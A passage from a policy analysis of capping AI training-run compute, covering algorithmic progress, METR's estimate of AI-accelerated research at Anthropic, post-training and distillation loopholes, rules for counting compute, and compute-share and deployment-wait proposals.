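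The same reasoning gives a rough estimate of how fast A would have grown if governments had frozen runs at their 2017 size. The Transformer would still have brought its 77-fold gain, and mixture-of-experts designs, which use only part of the model for each token, might have doubled that. Together, these gains would average about 1.6-fold a year from 2012 to 2023. If C would otherwise grow 4.5-fold a year, it would take a little over four years under the cap to match one year of uncapped progress.

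Tadepalli also includes in the pool a rate of about 9% a year, which is too low for estimating progress under a cap. It counts only improvements that help equally at every size, which added up to 2.6-fold over the 11 years. It leaves out the gain from inventing the Transformer, which a cap would not have prevented. If A did grow that slowly under a cap, a year of uncapped progress would take almost 18 years.

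Measuring A against an old method can also suggest rapid algorithmic progress when nobody has improved on current methods. Gundlach and colleagues describe a series of mixture-of-experts models that differ only in size. Compared with LSTMs, the series appears to become 63% more efficient each year, but compared with ordinary Transformers, it is always twice as efficient. Under a cap, this apparent progress would stop at once.

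### Would a cap slow research on methods, or speed it up?

Gundlach and colleagues think that limits on computation, including legal ones, could substantially slow algorithmic progress. One reason is that a valuable invention may look mediocre or even harmful in small runs, so researchers may not recognise its value until they try it in a large one.

A cap at today's level would make this problem worse only above the cap. Developers could still try any method in runs of up to 10²⁷ FLOP, and while the cap lasted they would have no use for a method that helps only in larger runs. They would lose what they might have learned from larger runs about training smaller ones, though it is hard to say how much that would have been.

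In *Will compute bottlenecks prevent an intelligence explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) estimated how easily researchers can make up for a shortage of computing. They found an elasticity of substitution of 2.58 when they counted all the computing used for research, which means researchers and chips could replace each other fairly easily. The elasticity was about zero when they counted only experiments near the size of the largest runs, so extra researchers would not help without more such experiments.

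If the second result is right, a cap might help researchers. Without a cap, an experiment near the frontier needs several times more compute each year because the largest runs keep growing. Under a cap, the experiment stays the same size, so a company that keeps adding chips can run more such experiments every year.

Money and staff would also move towards efficiency, because it would be one of the few ways left to beat a competitor. At first the shift in computing would be small. In the simplified company described earlier, a cap displaced 4 of the 64 units of research computing, so moving all of them to experiments would add less than a tenth to the company's research. The shift would grow in later years, as the company received chips it had meant for much larger runs.

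Extra research effort on this scale would not make up for the frozen C. Tadepalli estimates that each doubling of cumulative research effort makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, and that research staff at the leading companies has grown about 2.4-fold a year. If training efficiency responds the same way, research effort would have to grow more than elevenfold a year for A alone to match the former growth of E. No company could hire people that fast, but one might be able to increase the number of AI systems doing research that fast.

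### How much research AI already does

Anthropic has published more than any other developer about how far AI has automated its research and development. In September 2026 it sorted this work into 378 kinds of task, weighted each by the staff time it took, and had its own models rate how far AI had automated it. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports that, by this measure, Claude led 26% of the work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February.

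Anthropic's earlier report *When AI builds itself* says that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code added to the company's main codebase in May. In the second quarter, a typical engineer added eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In a March survey of 130 research staff, the median respondent reported producing about four times as much as they would without AI. Anthropic expects the true figure to be somewhat lower, because people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them.

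Claude does best when someone else has set the goal. For example, Anthropic asks each new model to speed up code that trains a small AI model. The average speed-up rose from about threefold in May 2025 to about 52-fold in April 2026, while a skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. These figures depend on how slow the original code was, so they don't mean that Anthropic trains its models 52 times as fast.

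Choosing what to do next is harder for models. Anthropic's staff found 129 moments when a researcher had taken a wrong turn, and asked models for a next step without showing them what followed. A separate Claude that could see how each session ended preferred the best model's suggestion to the researcher's in 64% of cases, up from 51% for the best model five months earlier. In another 127 cases, where the researcher had chosen well, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

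Faster work on some tasks does not speed up the whole project by the same amount. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. If AI instantly completed the 26% of work that it leads and gave no help with the rest, the whole project would take 74% as long, a speedup of only 1.35 times. Anthropic has already run into this problem because its staff cannot review code as quickly as Claude writes it.

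Estimates also differ on how much AI progress speeds up when staff work faster, since experiments still take time and chips. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, by the AI safety research group Redwood Research, quotes Anthropic's estimate that doubling overall progress would require a productivity gain about ten times as large as the one Anthropic had observed. Redwood is very sceptical of this and guesses that making staff about five times as fast would be enough.

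### METR's assessment

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI models, tried to measure the overall effect. Its staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, interviewing about 15 employees and studying internal test results, training compute and staffing. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration, and that METR tentatively attributes about 80% of it to AI.

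The estimate is uncertain. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports a 1.9-fold speed-up in the main analysis (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses of the scores give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models lowers the figure to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to the tests than other companies' are.

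Readers also cannot check most of the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers. In August, Anthropic had said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". But according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version of the same report said the true figure was plausibly above two.

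Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the rate of frontier progress nearly doubled from April 2024, around when developers turned to reinforcement learning and longer reasoning. METR's comparison period began only a month earlier, so the rate that Anthropic has since roughly doubled already includes most of that speed-up.

### If efficiency grew tenfold a year

Suppose that automated research raised the yearly growth of A from threefold to tenfold. The time needed under a cap to repeat a year of the former progress would fall to

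ln 13.5 / ln 10 = 2.60 / 2.30 ≈ 1.1 years

At that rate, AI under a cap would progress at almost the same pace as before, when C and A both grew, and that pace had already alarmed many people. The cap would still slow AI down, because without it E would now grow 45-fold a year. A year of uncapped progress would take ln 45 / ln 10, or about 1.7 years, under a cap.

Tenfold annual growth in A is within METR's range. If capability rises with the logarithm of E and C still grows 4.5-fold a year, raising A's growth from threefold to tenfold makes overall progress about 1.46 times as fast. METR's lower figure of 1.4 corresponds to about 8.5-fold growth in A, and its main estimate, rounded to two, corresponds to about 40-fold growth. If A grew 40-fold a year under a cap, developers would repeat a year of the old progress in a little over eight months.

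These conversions are rough because Anthropic's own runs may not have grown 4.5-fold a year, and because the test scores also reflect gains from reinforcement learning and longer reasoning, some of which may use computation that a cap would limit. Still, if METR's main estimate is roughly right, the 2.4-year delay is out of date for at least one leading company.

The rapid improvement in OpenAI's perplexity figures since GPT-5.3 is weaker evidence of the same kind. Raschka says the figures confirm that pre-training is not reaching a plateau, but he would like to see them plotted against training FLOP. OpenAI plotted them against dates, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the improvement came from larger runs and how much from better methods and data. A cap would stop only the gains from larger runs. The industry's largest run has grown slowly in recent years, which suggests that methods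 and data contributed a good deal, but OpenAI's own runs may have grown faster, since GPT-5's was unusually small.

### Could progress run away under a cap?

The calculations so far assume that A grows at a steady rate. If AI improves the methods for building AI, the rate itself could rise. Tom Davidson, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, explained when progress would accelerate in a talk at Anthropic in 2023. He imagined an AI researcher that writes one paper a month. After three months and three papers, it has doubled the efficiency of its own software, so the same chips can run two copies. The two copies would finish the next doubling in two months if it took four papers, but would need four months if it took eight. Progress accelerates as long as each doubling takes less than twice as much work as the one before.

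Davidson cited evidence from image recognition that the second doubling had taken slightly less than twice the work, just enough for progress to accelerate. Three years later, Tadepalli's estimate is about as close to that threshold. Each doubling of research effort yields 1.07 doublings of efficiency, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 2.52. Tadepalli adds a second condition, that AI must take over the remaining human tasks fast enough to keep people from holding up progress. Both conditions held in 49% of simulations. That figure only reflects how widely the published estimates differ and is not a forecast that a runaway is 49% likely.

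Tadepalli's model holds the total number of chips fixed, which is much stricter than a size cap. A company under a size cap could keep buying chips and use them to run more AI researchers. If progress can keep accelerating with a fixed number of chips, capping the size of individual runs would not prevent it.

However, the model leaves out the computing power that researchers need for experiments, and Davidson considered this the strongest objection to a runaway. Another objection is that many new methods require retraining an AI model from scratch, which takes months. Davidson replied that developers could shorten the runs. A developer whose methods had become 10,000 times as efficient could train for one month instead of three and still gain more than 3,000-fold.

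He thought such a gain was possible in a single year if AI took over all research and made software progress ten times as fast. A year of progress at the former rate would then take between three and four months, with no growth in C. AI has not yet taken over all research, but Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, puts the chance of an AI model fully training its successor by the end of 2028 at more than 60%.

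### When a cap slows progress a lot, a little or hardly at all

The table shows how the delay changes with the growth of A. The second and third columns compare a cap with uncapped development at the same rate of algorithmic progress. Uncapped runs grow 4.5-fold a year in the second column and 1.8-fold, the recent rate, in the third. The last column compares a cap with the old pace, when E grew 13.5-fold a year.

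| Yearly growth in A under the cap | Years for one uncapped year, if runs would grow 4.5-fold | Years for one uncapped year, if runs would grow 1.8-fold | Years to repeat one year of the old progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 4.7 | 2.5 | 6.4 |
| 3-fold | 2.4 | 1.5 | 2.4 |
| 10-fold | 1.7 | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| 40-fold | 1.4 | 1.2 | 0.7 |

A cap could make a year's progress take four years or more if three conditions held: companies were about to return to rapid growth in the size of runs, most of the gains from new methods depended on that growth, and AI remained an assistant that speeds up research only modestly. The MIT results make the second condition plausible for the years up to 2023.

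If A grows between threefold and tenfold, and runs would otherwise have grown about as fast as in the past, two years of uncapped progress would take between three and five years under a cap. A government with a clear plan for the extra time might find this moderate delay very valuable.

A cap would hardly slow progress if companies did not want much larger runs anyway, or if automated research improved algorithmic efficiency so fast that training compute no longer mattered much. Evidence from Anthropic suggests that automated research may already be having this effect, although the evidence comes from one company and mostly from tasks with clear answers.

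A cap would also weaken automated research somewhat, because a model trained in a larger run would probably be better at research. The cap would therefore make A grow more slowly, and the delay would be longer than the second and third columns show. The effect would be largest if the cap came before AI could do most of the research, because delaying a better model would also delay the research it would have done.

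## How much capability can be added outside the capped run?

Developers can make a model more capable without a larger pre-training run by giving it more post-training, letting it reason for longer before it answers, connecting it to tools and other agents, or training it on a stronger model's outputs. According to Raschka, a model gets its knowledge from pre-training, post-training lets it access that knowledge, and the software around it lets it apply that knowledge. If this is right, a size cap limits a model's knowledge more than its abilities.

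### More reinforcement learning

In an early measurement, the joint article by Epoch AI and the DeepMind writers compares GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, with o1-high, a reasoning model that OpenAI probably built on it. GPT-4o scored 48% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and o1-high scored 77%. On the hardest problems in the MATH collection (Level 5), the score rose from 50% to 95%. The extra training probably took less than a tenth of GPT-4o's pre-training compute, and the writers think the same amount of further pre-training would have changed the scores very little. But o1-high also reasons at length before each answer, so post-training alone did not produce the whole gain.

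They give a second example in which the starting model is known. DeepSeek's R1-Zero improved from 10% to 71% on a 2024 American mathematics competition over 8,000 steps of reinforcement learning. That training took about a fifth as much computation as pre-training the base model.

*Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports newer figures from Kaplan's reply to Pachocki. The figures are on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

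| Model | Log-perplexity on OpenAI's test | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.902 to 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.902 to 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 to 0.904 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

OpenAI thus gained 22 points with almost no change in how well its models predicted text. GPT-4.5, which took about ten times GPT-4's pre-training compute, scored only 10 points above GPT-4o. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also had nearly identical pre-training results and scored 130, 133 and 140. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) points out that the scores are not perfectly comparable, because Anthropic tested the models with different settings.

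Ivanov looked for the same effect in 19 reasoning models with published parameters, released between January 2025 and July 2026. He fitted a formula that predicts a model's capability score from its base model's perplexity and its release date. At a fixed perplexity, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, which is 52% of the 13.3 points a year for the best open models overall (95% confidence interval: 35% to 75%). Ivanov is unsure whether this holds for the leading closed models, especially under a limit that left developers few other ways to improve. A size cap would probably slow progress less than his figure implies, because pre-training can also improve at a fixed size.

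A cap covers reinforcement learning only if its drafters include it. Even then, many developers would have plenty of room for more training. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models took less than 10²⁶ FLOP, including post-training, so the company could train one of them further, using nine times the original compute, before reaching a cap of 10²⁷ FLOP.

A model that had already used most of the allowance in pre-training would exhaust it much sooner. The joint article estimates that computation for reasoning training grew tenfold every three to five months. If it grew tenfold every four months, post-training that began at 1% of pre-training computation would match it after eight months.

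The drafters would also have to count the computation used to generate the model's attempts at each task, not just the computation used to train on them. Generating a token takes about two operations per active parameter, and training on it takes about six. If a developer generates ten attempts of equal length and trains on only one, generation takes about 20 operations per active parameter for every six used in training. A rule that counted only the training would miss more than three-quarters of the computation.

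### Longer reasoning

Longer reasoning adds nothing to the training total, and for any one task it takes very little compute compared with a frontier run. A model with 100 billion active parameters uses about 2 × 10¹¹ operations per token it writes. Even a billion tokens of work on a single problem would take 2 × 10²⁰ FLOP, or one five-millionth of the cap.

The benefit depends on whether the model can use the extra tokens. In *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, Tillman (2026) distinguishes models that improve only up to the largest amount of computation they used per task in training from models that keep improving beyond it. He calls the ability to keep improving "compute extrapolation". For example, a model with this ability might do better with a million tokens even if no training attempt ran past 100,000. Tillman thinks the ability is recent and that developers are still learning to produce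 it. He expects further gains from better management of what a model keeps in its context and from dividing work among several agents.

A model can do more when it runs for longer, so a fixed training run is a poor guide to future capability. Testers might find a model harmless when it has an hour to work, and a customer with a large budget might later run the same model for a month. Tillman therefore expects testing for dangerous capabilities to become much harder.

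The combined effect of reinforcement learning and longer reasoning has been large. According to Epoch AI, the best score on its index has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models that do not reason. Nobody has cleanly separated the two contributions, because reinforcement learning teaches a model to use the longer reasoning.

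### Tools and teams of agents

Tools also add capability without further training. Claude Code is one example, and Epoch AI and the DeepMind writers also show that o3 performs much better with tools than without them. The developer pays for engineering work and the extra inference.

Under the Frontier Model Forum's counting rules, models that work together count as one only if the developer trained them together, at least in part. A chat model and a separately trained safety filter therefore count as two. By the same rule, a developer could have a thousand copies of a model trained with 10²⁷ FLOP divide up a research project and still comply with the cap, however much they achieved together. If the developer jointly trained several different models to cooperate, it would have to add up their training compute.

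### Learning from a stronger model

In distillation, a "student" model learns from a stronger "teacher" model. DistilBERT, an early student, kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 40% fewer parameters and about 3% of the computation. Meta used a larger Llama 4 model, Behemoth, to help train the small and mid-sized ones. Developers also use strong models to write ordinary training text. Writing that text with GPT-4o took about a quarter of the pre-training budget for Microsoft's phi-4, an unusually large share.

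Current rules usually count only the student model's training run. The EU AI Act also counts the computation used to generate synthetic data, but President Biden's since-revoked executive order did not. Epoch AI and writers at DeepMind say the rules also omit reward models, which score another model's attempts during reinforcement learning. OpenAI's researchers partly credited such models for their gold-medal result at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad.

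Distillation matters most when the cap is low. If MIRI's cap of 10²⁴ FLOP applied to new models while Astra stayed in service, developers could use Astra to teach small models far more than they would learn from raw text. If the cap were set at Astra's size, new models could be as large as their teacher. A developer could still use one run of 10²⁷ FLOP to produce training data for the next, and repeat the process. The third model would then draw on a total of 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP of training, although each run complied with the cap.

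### GPT-5 as a natural experiment

With GPT-5, OpenAI improved its main model while making the final training run smaller. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) explains that until September 2024, developers typically spent about 100 times as much computation on pre-training as on post-training. New reasoning methods then made tripling post-training computation at least as useful as tripling pre-training computation.

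Epoch AI illustrates the saving with GPT-4.5, supposing that it cost $200 million to pre-train and $2 million to post-train. With the new methods, $20 million of pre-training and the same $2 million of post-training could give equal performance, cutting the total from $202 million to $22 million. Epoch AI describes the tenfold saving in pre-training as a rough estimate that depends on the test used.

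OpenAI's later figures fit this account. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI did not match GPT-4.5's pre-training results again until about GPT-5.5, as one would expect if the first GPT-5 models had smaller pre-training runs. The comparison is of perplexity, which does not measure the number of operations used in training, so it supports Epoch AI's estimate but does not confirm the figure.

*Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting* used eight Llama 3 models of different sizes to estimate how test scores rise with pre-training compute, and found that GPT-4.5 did at least as well as the trend predicted. Larger runs therefore still seemed to work, but they were an expensive way to improve a model. Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer he believes OpenAI considered GPT-4.5 worse at coding than Anthropic's smaller Claude 3.6 Sonnet, which he called "a big disaster" from OpenAI's point of view.

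Other developers also made progress without much larger runs. Most of the best models released in the two and a half years after GPT-4, including o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, used less than three times GPT-4's training compute. If governments had capped training runs at that level in March 2023, these models would have been legal.

The next two and a half years may go differently under a cap. The saving came from applying a new technique to a stage that developers had barely scaled, and they cannot scale that stage up from 1% of the budget a second time. Epoch AI wrote in September 2025 that post-training could not keep growing at its recent rate for much more than a year. Post-training also needs suitable tasks and data, which take time to design, and experiments on large models are slow.

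GPT-5 may also have benefited from larger models. Epoch AI notes that a developer could use a large model to write training data for a smaller one. If OpenAI did this with GPT-4.5, a cap below the size of GPT-4.5's training run would have made GPT-5's smaller run less successful. Once OpenAI had the chips, it went back to a larger run for Astra, which it presumably would not have paid for if more post-training on a GPT-5-sized model had worked as well.

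### Will post-training run out?

Pachocki attributes surprising new capabilities mainly to better pre-training. Larsen and colleagues think post-training alone could plausibly turn existing pre-trained models into a "superhuman AI researcher" fairly efficiently. Such a system could then probably build smarter successors despite a limit on perplexity. They are unsure to what extent further post-training depends on better pre-trained models.

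Both could be right, because Pachocki is talking about capabilities nobody planned, and the AI Futures Project about a capability that companies deliberately train for. Much of AI research also suits reinforcement learning, since software can check whether a program runs faster or a small model predicts better.

Post-training probably needs a strong base model, because reinforcement learning has little to learn from if the model never succeeds. A model that solves a problem once in a hundred tries has a 47% chance of at least one success in 64 attempts. If it succeeds once in a million tries, the chance is about one in 16,000. A better pre-trained model may succeed often enough to learn from a problem that a weaker model almost never solves. But developers can sometimes help the weaker model learn by starting with easier problems or giving credit for partial solutions.

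OpenAI's mathematics results support Pachocki, since they began with a model whose log-perplexity was about 0.76, but the wider record is less favourable to him. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) calculate that OpenAI's log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast. Radar Digital notes that general capability scores did not speed up to match. If better prediction were the main source of new capability, those scores would probably have shown at least some comparable jump.

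According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR's researchers hypothesize that the gap between OpenAI's perplexity and capability measures may arise because models differ in how well they use additional output tokens. *gw's Shortform* (2026) offers a simpler account of the fall in perplexity itself: OpenAI failed to scale up pre-training for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. If so, the fall since February reflects catching up and is a poor guide to how fast pre-training will improve next year.

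A late 2026 comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread begun in 2024, strengthens the case for post-training. Its author points out that the pace of progress roughly doubled at OpenAI in 2024 but at Anthropic only in late 2025. He suggests that both changes had the same cause, large-scale reinforcement learning, which Anthropic may have adopted later. If he is right, METR's estimate overstates the effect of AI's help with research, and the faster pace lasted for at least a year at OpenAI before pre-training began to improve again.

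The companies could settle much of this by experiment. A developer could take one pre-trained model from 2025, increase its reinforcement learning tenfold, then tenfold again, and see whether each step added as many points as the last. Scores rose 15.5 points from GPT-4o to o1 but only 6.5 from o1 to o3, which would suggest diminishing returns if each step multiplied the training by a similar amount. The developer could also give identical post-training to two base models with different perplexities. If the gap in their performance grew as post-training increased, Pachocki's view would gain support. The tests should include work without checkable answers, such as choosing research questions, because a model could excel at programming exercises and still be unable to direct a project.

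Even a clear win for Pachocki would not show that a size cap restrains the capabilities he expects. GPT-4.5's run was about ten times the size of GPT-4's and lowered log-perplexity by roughly 0.03. At that rate, going from GPT-4.5's size to Astra's, about a fivefold increase, would lower it by another 0.02. OpenAI has lowered it from 0.876 to about 0.76. Doing that through size alone would have required a run some 2,500 times larger than GPT-4.5's, so most of the improvement must have come from better methods and data, unless the measurement is misleading. It may exaggerate the change, because OpenAI's test uses code and recent models train more heavily on code.

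### What should count toward the cap?

Drafters could count the compute used for pre-training only, for all training of one model, or for training and inference together. In *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, Caputo (2025) warned that governments were writing laws on the assumption that AI would advance through larger pre-training runs, just as companies were turning to reasoning. A cap on pre-training alone would repeat that mistake.

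| What the cap counts | What it leaves unlimited | Ordinary product work it could stop |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | Post-training, reasoning, tools and agents | Almost none |
| All training of one model | Reasoning, tools and agents | Updates to a model already at the limit |
| All training plus all inference | Little for that model, but the company can switch to another | Serving a popular model |

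A cap on pre-training would barely affect product teams. They could still fine-tune a model for a customer, teach it to use a new tool or correct its bad habits without any limit. The company could also put far more computation into reinforcement learning. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, relays Anthropic's warning that a limit on pre-training would encourage this, although reinforcement learning has its own alignment problems. A developer might even declare pre-training finished early and continue the remaining text prediction under another name.

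Counting all training toward the cap would close that gap but make maintenance harder. Suppose a company finishes a model at 9.9 × 10²⁶ FLOP and each monthly update takes 10²⁴ FLOP. After ten updates the model would reach the cap, and the company could no longer retrain it to fix a security flaw or refuse a newly discovered kind of misuse. Companies would probably stop the main run earlier and keep some of the allowance for repairs.

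Companies would also make separate versions of a model. Suppose a company built two specialised models from the same base of 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP and trained each with a further 3 × 10²⁶. Each model would total 9 × 10²⁶, so the company would comply with the cap despite using 1.2 × 10²⁷ overall. Under the Frontier Model Forum's rules, it would exceed the cap only if it combined the two models and trained them together.

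Regulators could exempt product and safety updates, but would then have to decide which updates qualified. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, face the same difficulty in a plan to limit the computing spent on capability research. They would exempt narrow product development and narrow safety work, but would rather count a harmless activity by mistake than miss one that speeds up AI. They suggest that regulators could drop one or both exemptions if they proved too hard to judge. Under a size cap, doing so would leave companies unable to repair their largest models.

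Counting all inference toward the cap would be much worse for products. If 100,000 chips could complete a training run of 10²⁷ FLOP in 116 days, they would reach the same total in about the same time by serving customers at the same rate. The company would then have to withdraw its model because it was heavily used, but could replace it with an equally capable one that had a fresh allowance. Limiting the inference used for each task would address the danger more directly, but would also stop customers from leaving an agent to work on a large program for several days.

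The most defensible rule would count all training of a model and the inference that feeds it, including attempts during reinforcement learning and text generated by a teacher model. Counting the teacher's own training as well would go too far, because a company with a legal model at the cap could then never distil it into a smaller, cheaper version, which is one of the most common things developers do for customers. The rule would still be hard to apply in some cases, such as when a company answers a customer's question and trains on the conversation six months later. The inference was an ordinary sale when it happened and only later became part of a training run.

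## Which further limits would make a cap hold capability down?

A cap on the size of training runs would leave most of a developer's research computing unrestricted, because final runs take up only about a tenth of it. Several proposals from 2026 would restrict the rest, or the research itself, and a government could add any of them to a cap.

### Required shares of computing

The AI Futures Project would require each frontier company to use at least 70% of its computing to serve outside customers and at least 25% for published safety research. That would leave at most 5% for experiments, training and any AI agents that help build better models. Larsen and Dean's later plan sets a looser limit of 15% on capability research.

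The safety work has to be public because a regulator would struggle to tell it apart from capability research. A company that used this computing to improve its models would pay the full cost and have to give the results to every competitor. But companies might keep their best code out of experiments they had to publish, which would make the safety work less relevant. The AI Futures Project would therefore start with a share of about 5%, allow some exceptions, and raise the share once the rules worked.

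The table applies these rules to the simplified company with 100 units of computing, each costing 1 a year. In the second row, the company divides the freed chips between customers and safeguards in the same ratio as now. The last two rows count safeguards as part of customer service or safety work, since the required shares leave no other room for them.

| Rule added to the cap | Capability research | Serving customers | Income per serving unit needed to break even |
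|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64 | 19 | 5.3 |
| 15% limit on capability research | 15 | About 60 | 1.7 |
| 70% for customers, 25% for published safety research | 5 | 70 | 1.4 |
| 100% for customers | 0 | 100 | 1.0 |

If customers bought all the extra capacity, even at much lower prices, the company could do better under the strictest rule than under a cap alone.

The last row is a halt under which companies could still earn revenue. They could use chips to serve customers, but all other chips would have to stand idle. The AI Futures Project recommends it as a stopgap that needs little preparation. Companies could partly get around it by generating training data in advance, and engineers could keep making existing models cheaper to run.

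With any of these shares, a company could also disguise research as sales. An outside firm could buy access to a model, use it to produce training data and sell the data back. The AI Futures Project would ban companies from buying AI-generated data and from training on customers' conversations.

A share rule still needs a size cap. Astra's final run took roughly 2% of OpenAI's computing budget for 2026, so a company of that size could use a 5% allowance for a single run 2.5 times as large. It would have none of its allowance left for experiments that year, but it could save good ideas and test them later.

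A fixed percentage also allows more research every year as companies buy chips. A model described by ronbodkin (2026), in *AI Takeoff*, a LessWrong post, uses compute growth of about 180% a year, or 2.8-fold. Cutting capability research from 64% to 15% divides its computing by 4.3, and at that growth rate the company would be back at its old level after

ln 4.3 / ln 2.8 ≈ 1.4 years

With a 5% limit, it would take about two and a half years. A regulator who wanted a lasting slowdown would have to keep lowering the percentage or limit the total.

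### How much delay a 15% limit would buy

In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published a week before Larsen and Dean's estimate, their colleagues Lifland, Halstead and others (2026) wrote that without a deliberate slowdown, AI would probably be able to replace all of a company's human researchers at some point in 2027. The one-year delay that Larsen and Dean expect from their 15% limit would move that to 2028.

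The forecast starts from METR's finding about Anthropic's faster progress, and it depends heavily on how quickly AI learns research taste, the judgement of which experiments are worth running. The AI Futures model assumes this improves by three standard deviations for each year of progress at the 2025 pace. With that figure, ronbodkin's adaptation of the model forecasts that AI will outperform top experts at almost all cognitive tasks in June 2027. If the part of research taste that is hard to train improves by only half a standard deviation, the date moves to February 2029. That 20-month difference is longer than the whole delay from the 15% limit.

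A simpler calculation gives an idea of the limit's immediate effect. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research:

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research computing^0.45

With the same researchers but 15/64 of the computing power, research would progress at about 52% of its former speed. If AI did all the labour and ran on the same restricted chips, labour would fall by the same proportion, and progress would slow to 23%. The limit would therefore slow research more as AI took over more of the work.

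Tadepalli argues that as AI made Anthropic's researchers more productive, the company had good reason to give them more computing power for experiments. Allowing for this reduces AI's share of the recent speed-up from METR's figure of 80% to less than half. If he is right, limiting research computing would act on a larger cause of the speed-up than limiting the use of AI in research.

Most of the delay from a fixed percentage would come early, while models were still relatively weak. The AI Futures Project considers this a serious flaw, because it would rather have the delay later, when mistakes would be more dangerous and models could help more with safety.

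Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, asks whether the computing for extra safety research should come from customers rather than from capability research. In Gan's economic model, taking it from customers cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the initial danger is smaller. Cutting capability research as well improves the result by no more than one percentage point. But the model limits how long a regulator may delay any capability, so it excludes the long slowdown that the AI Futures Project hopes to achieve. It is therefore better evidence for doing more safety research than against restricting capability research.

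### Making new models wait

Under a size cap, a company can still use each new model to help build the next. The AI Futures Project suggests allowing only models that finished training at least nine months earlier to do AI research. Amodei's version of this limit would begin with a wait of 60 to 90 days for significantly more capable models, and an agency could lengthen it substantially (quoted in Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*).

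Anthropic has adopted an experimental 14-day wait. Parekh notes that it exempts safety and security work, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the wait could grow over time. A company can sell its new model during the wait, so it loses little immediate revenue and mainly gives up some research speed.

An invented example shows how the delay builds up. Suppose each new model does research twice as fast as the last, and developing a successor takes 12 months of work at the original speed. Without a wait, the next three generations take 6, 3 and 1.5 months. With a two-month wait, the company spends the first two months of each generation working at half speed:

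- The first takes 2 months at the old speed and 5 at the new one, or 7 in all.
- The second takes 2 + 2 = 4 months.
- The third takes 2 + 0.5 = 2.5 months.

Each two-month wait delays the next model by only one month, because research continues with the previous model. The delay matters more as progress speeds up, adding a sixth to the time the first generation takes but two-thirds to the time the third takes. A fixed share of computing does the opposite. Because the wait matters less when progress is slow, people who doubt that AI will improve itself rapidly have less reason to object to it.

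Estimates from the AI Futures model are in keeping with this. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, also found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. Lifland looked at two earlier milestones:

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 60 to 90 days' wait | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |
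| 14 days' wait | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

He estimates the effect of Anthropic's six-week pre-training delay at only two or three days, though he thinks the model understates it a little. All these figures come from one model and are very uncertain.

Amodei hopes that pacing will provide an extra year or two. A one-year delay would need a wait of almost six months at the ratio Gould and Bostock found for a 60-day wait. It would probably need a longer one, because longer waits seem to add less delay per day. The nine-month rule might be enough.

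Lifland considers 14 days useful practice. Häggström (2026) is much harsher in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. He had compared AI development to driving at 90 km/h through fog near the Grand Canyon, and had taken Amodei's first essay as an offer to slow to 50. He now thinks 85 would be a more accurate figure for that offer, and that the car needs to stop.

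The rule would be easy to weaken. A company could release a series of small improvements, none of them "significantly" more capable than the last. Lifland's estimates generously assume that the wait applies to every one. Auditors would have to decide when a model was helping with AI research, which might be difficult when an engineer asks for help with ordinary code. If the wait covered only a company's own use, a rival could buy access to the new model and use it for AI research immediately.

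In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (LessWrong, 2026), elifland and romeo judge a limit on research compute to be about as good as a deployment lag, or slightly better. They would ideally use both, because the limit slows research immediately and the lag has more effect later. Neither works if a company can do the forbidden research on unmonitored chips, so both depend on reliable accounts of how the company uses its compute.

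### Banning the research itself

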